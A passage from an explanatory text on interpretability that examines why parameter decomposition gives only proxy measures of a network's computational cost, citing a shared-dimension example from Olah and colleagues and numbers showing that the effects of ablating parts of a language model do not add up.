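The parts, together with a small remainder, sum exactly to the original weights, and the formula assigns each active part a description length. Neither fact guarantees that the costs of features add up. Olah and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The network has to double both features, which takes a single weight of 2. Each feature alone would also need a weight of 2, so adding the two separate circuits would give an incorrect weight of 4.

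Parameter decomposition can treat this weight as one part that serves two features. That makes the part's cost clear, but not each feature's share of it. In less tidy cases, features share only some of a weight. Olah and colleagues suspect that the combined weight is then sometimes closer to the maximum of the separate weights than to their sum. If that is common in real models, splitting weights into a sum of parts will not recover the separate circuits.

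The effects of parts don't add up either. After the text "<u,v", the language model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two important parts lowers this to 0.158, and removing the other lowers it to 0.243. On a logarithmic scale, these losses are 1.24 and 0.81, which add up to 2.05. Removing both parts lowers the probability to 0.046, a loss of 2.48, which is 0.42 more than the sum. On the probability scale, however, the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

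Parameter decomposition therefore gives a steadier count than activation dictionaries, but it measures something narrower than the cost of a computation. It measures the rank of the parts and how often the network needs them. Bushnaq and colleagues call both measures proxies, because the weights in use can have a short description even when their interactions through the neurons are complicated to describe.
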